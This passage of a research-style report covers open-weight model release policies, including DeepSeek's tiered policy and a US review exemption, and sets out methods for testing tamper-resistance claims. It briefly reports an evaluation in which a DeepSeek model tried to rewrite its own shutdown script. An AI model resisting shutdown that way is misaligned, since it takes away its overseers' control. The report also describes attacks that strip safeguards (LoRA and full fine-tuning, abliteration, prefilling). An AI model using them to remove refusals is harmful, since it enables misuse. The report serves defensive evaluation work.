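Small increases can also add up to a large one. If ten developers in turn release models that each score three points above the last, each can truthfully say that its release added little, but together they have raised the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well.

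Closed models are a poor substitute for open ones in this calculation, because an attacker who gets harmful help from a closed model today may not have the same access next month.

The right comparison also depends on the field. In the benchmark results that Amazon (2026) published with its open-weight model Ergo, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on a software engineering test, ahead of every closed model listed. On a scientific computing test, it scored 35.7, about half the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A developer who cited a single overall gap between open and closed models would miss this difference.

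### DeepSeek's release policy

The Chinese developer DeepSeek turned marginal risk into a formal test in December 2026. Its policy requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek assigns the model to one of three levels:

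| Level | Capability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | Further analysis of whether the model could cross defined "red lines" |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading models | Proof of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

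DeepSeek's internal ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 and above, according to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This is stricter than a test of marginal risk alone, because a model that matches the best open one still has to pass an absolute test. But the boundary between L1 and L2 rises whenever anyone releases a stronger open model, so a model that needs the committee's approval this year might not need it next year.

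DeepSeek says it will test models intended for download with the filters from its online services turned off. ChinaTechNews describes an outside evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. Results from the online service would have been a poor guide to how the downloaded model behaves.

Turning off the filters is still a very weak attack, because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. On the test of long answers about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero with no outside filter. A model that refused the same way could score below the strongest open model on such a test and be placed in L1, even if it would reach L2 after fine-tuning. Neither 刘's report nor The News International's *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026) mentions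 fine-tuning attacks, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek plans to run them.

The policy's status is also uncertain. The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by December 4, a day after publication, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

### What other developers disclose

As of early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of published pre-release fine-tuning attacks on only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss. The technical reports for most leading open-weight models included no tampering tests. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may overlook dangerous abilities or add superficial safeguards that improve their scores.

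Amazon released Ergo in December 2026 and said its open weights would let customers run the model on their own hardware and adapt it to their own data. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, an account of its safety practices, Amazon describes "maximal capability assessments" that it carries out before deploying a model. That term could include malicious fine-tuning or mean only thorough testing of the unmodified model. The passage also concerns Nova, a different family of Amazon models, so it is weak evidence about how Amazon tested Ergo.

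Ergo's license allows people to fine-tune, alter and sell the model but forbids them to deliberately bypass its safeguards. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), by the day after the release people were using Hugging Face, a site for distributing models, to share versions without those safeguards. The license may discourage companies that worry about lawsuits, but it won't stop someone who is planning a crime.

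Ergo's size is probably a bigger obstacle. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of the latest data-center processors. An ordinary home computer can't run it, but an attacker with some money could rent the hardware.

Some developers work on safeguards for settings where they don't expect anyone to tamper with the model. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes extra safety training for NVIDIA's open Nemotron models, and gives the example of an analyst using one on a defense agency's isolated network. An analyst who can only type requests can't alter the weights, and the agency has no reason to remove the refusals. Safety training can be useful there even if it offers almost no protection against tampering.

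### Government policy

The US government's main review of new models leaves out the ones that are easiest to tamper with. Under guidelines that officials discussed with AI companies in August 2026, developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with leading hacking abilities for testing before release. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, citing people familiar with the plan, that open-weight models from American companies would be exempt. The White House did not plan to publish the guidelines, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

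The argument that American open models add little risk because they are less capable than the best closed ones doesn't justify the exemption, even though Ergo did trail the current closed models on most tasks in Amazon's tests. Only models with leading hacking abilities would meet the capability threshold for a review, so weaker open models would escape it without an exemption. The exemption matters only for open models strong enough to qualify, for which a test before release would be most valuable because nobody can fix or withdraw them afterwards.

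Governments have fewer options once the weights are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could enforce a ban on open-weight models and how a ban would affect countries that want control over their own technology.

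### The case for release and the case for caution

Open weights have benefits that a closed service can't fully match. Outside researchers can examine the model itself. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available. Organizations can keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. DeepSeek argues that open models help defenders, who can adapt them to their own needs. These benefits are largest for capable models, which are also the ones that could do the most harm.

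The case for caution rests partly on harm that altered open-weight models have already caused. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People have also fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Sites that host models struggle to find the ones that break their rules. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone which model another one came from. This may help them trace altered copies, but it doesn't remove those copies from people's computers.

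For most models, the benefits probably justify release, because attackers already have alternatives that are about as good. The case for caution is much stronger when a model would give attackers a substantial new ability. To justify releasing it, the developer would need either a safeguard that withstands strong attacks, which nobody has convincingly demonstrated, or good evidence that the model's capabilities stay below a dangerous level after a serious attempt to make it harmful.

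A developer who is unsure can release the model in stages. Casper and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of users or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model while the developer keeps the weights. They note that a developer using such a service as a trial would usually want to leave the training data unrestricted, to see how people might misuse the model. Such a trial could reveal attacks that the developer's own team had missed. It would reveal less about careful attackers, who could wait until the weights were public and then work unobserved.

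## How should a tamper-resistance claim be tested and worded?

Developers should state which attacks a safeguard is meant to survive, try hard to break it with those attacks, and claim only what the failed attempts support. The procedure below adapts the 2019 checklist for image defenses to attacks on weights. Like the checklist, it can expose weak evidence but can't prove that a safeguard is secure.

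### Stating the claim

Before running any attack, testers should write down the attacker's goal, methods, data and budget. They should also set the harm score at which the safeguard counts as broken and the minimum ability, relative to the undefended model, that the attacked model must have for the attack to count. If the released model is already below that minimum, the claim fails without any attack. Setting these terms in advance helps prevent what happened with TAR, whose developers saw LoRA attacks succeed and still claimed broad resistance.

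A training step is a poor unit for the budget because it can contain any number of examples. By a standard approximation, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 steps with eight 500-token examples each take about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. With 64 examples per step, they take eight times as many. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures attacks on language models in arithmetic operations for a similar reason. The count doesn't depend on the hardware and puts very different attacks on one scale, but it leaves out the cost of data and expertise, which testers have to state separately.

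Testers who use an ability floor should also check the quality of the model's harmful answers. Kuo and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep two copies of a model and send only the harmful requests to the altered one. A loss of general ability then matters only if it makes the harmful answers worse.

### Making the attacks strong enough

Testers should run every attack on an undefended copy of the model. An attack that fails on that copy is too weak to test the safeguard. If an attack succeeds on both models at about the same budget, the safeguard adds no protection against that attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a copy that keeps every other change the developers made and lacks only the defense. Otherwise, testers may credit the safeguard with the effect of something else, such as extra refusal training. The ME-Net paper made this kind of mistake.

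Testers should next search for the best attack settings on the defended model itself, as Hossain and colleagues did with 40 configurations per attack. Settings that suit an undefended model may fail on the defended one for a reason an attacker could easily fix, such as the short warm-up in the original attacks on TAR. One success within the budget refutes the claim. However, the best of 40 noisy scores is partly luck, so testers should choose the settings on one set of requests and measure harm on another. They should also include attacks that the developers did not use to train the safeguard, because a defense can overfit to the attacks used in training.

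Testers should then repeat the attack with different random seeds, more than one training program, harmful data from several sources, and both full and LoRA fine-tuning. A success with any combination counts against the claim. The original tests of RepNoise and TAR went wrong in nearly all of these respects. Testers should also confirm that new seeds change the order of the data, because the software TAR's developers used had overridden their seeds. But a few diverse, well-tuned attacks are more useful than many similar ones, and the 2019 checklist recommends reporting them in a short table.

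Testers should start with attacks that require no training, because these take little compute. Besides abliteration, Kuo and colleagues tested prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant reply and the model continues from there. On a 3-billion-parameter model protected by SEAM, prefilling raised the rate of harmful answers from 3% to 20%, and abliteration raised it to 41%. Together they raised it to 80%, so testers should also try combinations. A successful attack of this kind refutes a general claim of tamper resistance, but not a claim limited to fine-tuning, which was all that SEAM's developers had tested. Casper and colleagues list other methods that researchers have not yet studied adversarially in this setting, including merging models and storing the weights at lower precision.

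Fine-tuning on harmless data tests two claims. If refusals disappear, the safeguard doesn't survive ordinary customization. If supposedly removed knowledge returns after training on unrelated text, the developers had only hidden it, as happened with RepNoise.

### Finding the point where the safeguard breaks

During each attack, testers should measure harm and ability at many points and continue past the claimed budget until the harm score stops rising. Zloczower and colleagues used 21 points, close together at the start and further apart later. If harm crosses the stated level within the budget while ability stays above the floor, the claim is false. If harm is still rising when the budget runs out, the resistance may end soon after. Running the attack for longer would have exposed the weak evaluation of Ensemble Diversity.

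Testers have to run short attacks separately, because one long run doesn't show what a short attack could do. The runs by Zloczower and colleagues began with 337 steps of warm-up, so by step 100 the model had received much smaller updates than an attacker with a shorter schedule would have made. Testers should also vary the number of different harmful examples, which Zloczower and colleagues kept at 9,000.

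Enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so some attack budget in the test should break it. If no attack succeeds at any length, the attacks are probably faulty, as in the Error Correcting Codes paper. VAA's result on Zephyr is unresolved because harmfulness stayed low for 3,375 steps, and Zloczower and colleagues say they don't know whether a longer attack would have worked. For self-destructing models, the large attack should also train on ordinary tasks, because further training on harmful data alone only ruins them more.

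### Attacking the particular defense

When an attack fails, testers should find out why and use what they learn to design a new one. By doing this, Qi and colleagues found the gentler start that broke TAR. If a tailored attack like this succeeds within the budget, the claim is false, however many standard attacks failed. The Robust Sparse Fourier Transform looked secure because its developers didn't investigate failed attacks and tailor new ones. A new attack may be faulty, so the 2019 checklist recommends trying it first on a defense that others have already broken. The public RepNoise and TAR models would be suitable.

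People outside the team should then attack the safeguard, using the exact model, the undefended copy and the developers' code. If they succeed within the stated limits, the developers' failed attempts no longer matter. Outside tests are the main protection against inflated claims, but researchers rarely do them. In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* put the ratio at one paper re-testing old defenses for every ten proposing new ones.

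For each attack, the final report should give both the worst result and the average. If the worst result crosses the harm level, the claim fails even if the average looks good, as it did for TAR.

### What failed attacks prove

Suppose that every run of an attack fails. If each run independently has a probability $p$ of succeeding, the chance that all $n$ runs fail is $(1-p)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this to find the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible:

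$$p_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

Carter and Woolson were writing about small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05, so with five failed runs $p_{\max}$ is $1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%. An attack that works 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about one time in twenty.

| Runs, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Tries an attacker would need, on average |
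|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | at least 2 |
| 20 | 14% | at least 7 |
| 60 | 5% | at least 20 |
| 300 | 1% | at least 100 |

Even 60 failed runs don't establish much of a barrier. If a run costs $30, an attacker with a 5% chance per run would spend about $600 on average to succeed once.

The runs also have to be independent. If a program uses the same seed every time, 60 runs amount to one. The 40 configurations in a tuning search don't count as independent runs either, because they are different attacks and the later ones depend on earlier results. Testers should therefore finish the search, then run the chosen attack with fresh seeds.

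These figures cover only the attacks that were tried, so even sixty runs of a badly designed attack are weak evidence of tamper resistance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but someone who looks for it deliberately may find it. Medical reviewers face a similar problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

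### One claim worked through

A developer might release an 8-billion-parameter model and say that its refusals "withstand 1,000 steps of fine-tuning", citing five failed attacks as evidence. The claim doesn't specify the data, the training method or the number of attempts, so an outside tester has to read it literally, as covering any ordinary kind of fine-tuning.

The tester counts an attack as successful if the StrongREJECT score reaches 0.30 while ability stays at 45% or more. That is 10% below the undefended model's 50%. The released model scores 48%, so it passes. The tester tunes the fine-tuning attacks on the defended model, then repeats them with fresh seeds. These are the invented results, in which every run kept ability above the floor:

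| Attack | Runs | Successes | Average harm | Worst harm | Worst harm, undefended copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, developer's settings | 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Full fine-tuning, tuned settings | 60 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, tuned settings | 20 | 6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Abliteration, 30 versions | 30 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
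| Full fine-tuning for 4,000 steps | 5 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The first four attacks use 1,000 steps. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning, so its six successes refute the claim. A summary could hide these successes, because the average harm score across the 125 runs in the first five rows is 0.11 and 95% of the attacks failed. But an attacker using LoRA would succeed after about three tries.

The developer could narrow the claim to full fine-tuning, where 60 failed attacks make a success rate above 5% implausible. This claim would be accurate but nearly useless, because LoRA is cheaper and an attacker can choose it instead. The result on harmless data is more valuable to customers, but with only ten runs the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, and that bound applies only to the dataset tested. The formula doesn't apply to abliteration, because the 30 versions are different edits,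 not repeated runs of one attack.

The results would justify this wording:

> The safeguard does not withstand 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning on public harmful data removed it in 6 of 20 runs. Full fine-tuning on the same data did not remove it in any of 60 runs of 1,000 steps, but did in all 5 runs of 4,000 steps. Refusals survived fine-tuning on one harmless dataset in all 10 runs, and none of 30 versions of abliteration removed them. We tested one model and did not try other harmful data.

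### Wording that claims too much or too little

Most exaggerated claims omit the limits of the test. Vague claims can be just as unhelpful, because no experiment could refute them and they leave out results that a reader could use. The examples below are also invented, and the first assumes that all 20 LoRA runs had failed.

| Too much | Too little | About right |
|---|---|---|
| "The safeguard withstands fine-tuning." | "The safeguard may make misuse harder in some settings." | "No run of 1,000 steps on this harmful dataset removed the safeguard (60 full, 20 LoRA). The same attacks broke the undefended model by step 30." |
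| "We removed the model's knowledge of dangerous biology." | "Unlearning remains an open problem." | "The model scores near chance on this test, and none of our attacks raised the score. It may still contain the knowledge." |
| "Only a well-funded expert could remove the safeguard." | "A determined attacker might succeed." | "The cheapest successful attack we found took 40 times as much computation as on the undefended model, or about $30." |

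As the last example shows, a claim that gives a cost increase as a multiple should also give the absolute figure, because forty times the original cost can still be only $30.

### Questions for a reader

Someone who reads a paper on a new safeguard can learn a lot by asking:

- What result would prove the claim false?
- How capable is the released model compared with the undefended one?
- Did the same attacks break an undefended copy?
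- Did the testers tune the attacks on the defended model?
- How many independent runs did each attack get, and what was the worst result?
- Did the testers try LoRA, harmless data and attacks without training?
- At what budget did the safeguard finally break?
- Has anyone outside the team attacked it?

If the paper doesn't answer the first question, the other answers are hard to interpret.

### Objections to strict testing

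Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every attack and that researchers don't yet know which configurations are redundant. But developers who find all this testing too expensive can use fewer questions and fewer attacks. Hossain and colleagues measured ability with 560 MMLU-Pro questions instead of the full test. When a model lost at least 10% of its MMLU-Pro score, it lost at least as much on each of four other ability tests in 79% to 89% of cases. Kuo and colleagues found that ten versions of abliteration, chosen in advance, achieved on average 85% of the success rate of all 96.

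Since one success refutes a claim, testers can also start with the cheapest attacks and stop when one works. At $30 a run, the 95 runs of 1,000 steps in the invented example would cost less than $3,000, not counting the tuning search or the attacks on the undefended copy. Testing the largest models would cost much more. A developer who can't afford thorough tests can still publish, but should make a smaller claim.

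Every safeguard fails if the attacker has an unlimited budget, so a tamper-resistance claim should state the budget it covers. For unlimited attacks on images, the 2019 checklist recommends reporting how large a change the attacker needed instead of how often the attack succeeded. For open-weight models, the equivalent is to report the smallest budget that breaks the safeguard, alongside the corresponding budget for the undefended model.

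Developers can state the attacker's budget in dollars, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does for jailbreaks. Its estimates depend on the price of each attempt, how common working jailbreaks are, and the cost of confirming that one works reliably. It distinguishes an attacker who screens candidates cheaply from one who tests every candidate in full. A developer who quotes a dollar figure for tampering should explain how they assume the attacker searches.

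Publishing an attack is more likely to help people misuse models for some safeguards than for others. Ways of removing refusals are already widely known, so publishing another adds little risk. For a model that never learned dangerous biology, a tested method and dataset could spare an attacker the hardest part of the work. Zloczower and colleagues limited the risk by using harmful data that was already public and publishing scores instead of harmful answers. They planned to release their code but not the attacked or defended models.

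Outside testing should happen before release, while the developer can still strengthen the safeguard or keep the weights private. Security researchers often report a software flaw privately and give the company time to fix it, but a developer can't fix weights that people have already downloaded. After release, testers can publish the type of attack, its budget and the result, and share the details only with researchers who need to check them. This makes the work harder to verify, but is probably justified for dangerous knowledge.

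Finally, strict standards might discourage people from developing partial defenses. Qi and colleagues accept that such defenses can be useful, for example if they stop harmless fine-tuning from removing refusals. Kuo and colleagues report a different partial gain. When they added training against abliteration to TAR, harmful fine-tuning succeeded on 43% of requests, down from 77% for the undefended model, and abliteration on 67%, down from 99%. These rates are far too high for a claim of resistance, but a developer who plans to release the model anyway might reasonably want the improvement.

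A modest gain like this still needs strict tests to confirm that it is real. Reviewers should judge a defense against what its paper claims, and be willing to accept a well-tested defense that helps only a little. If they accept only broad claims of resistance, developers will have a reason to make such claims and avoid the tests that would refute them.
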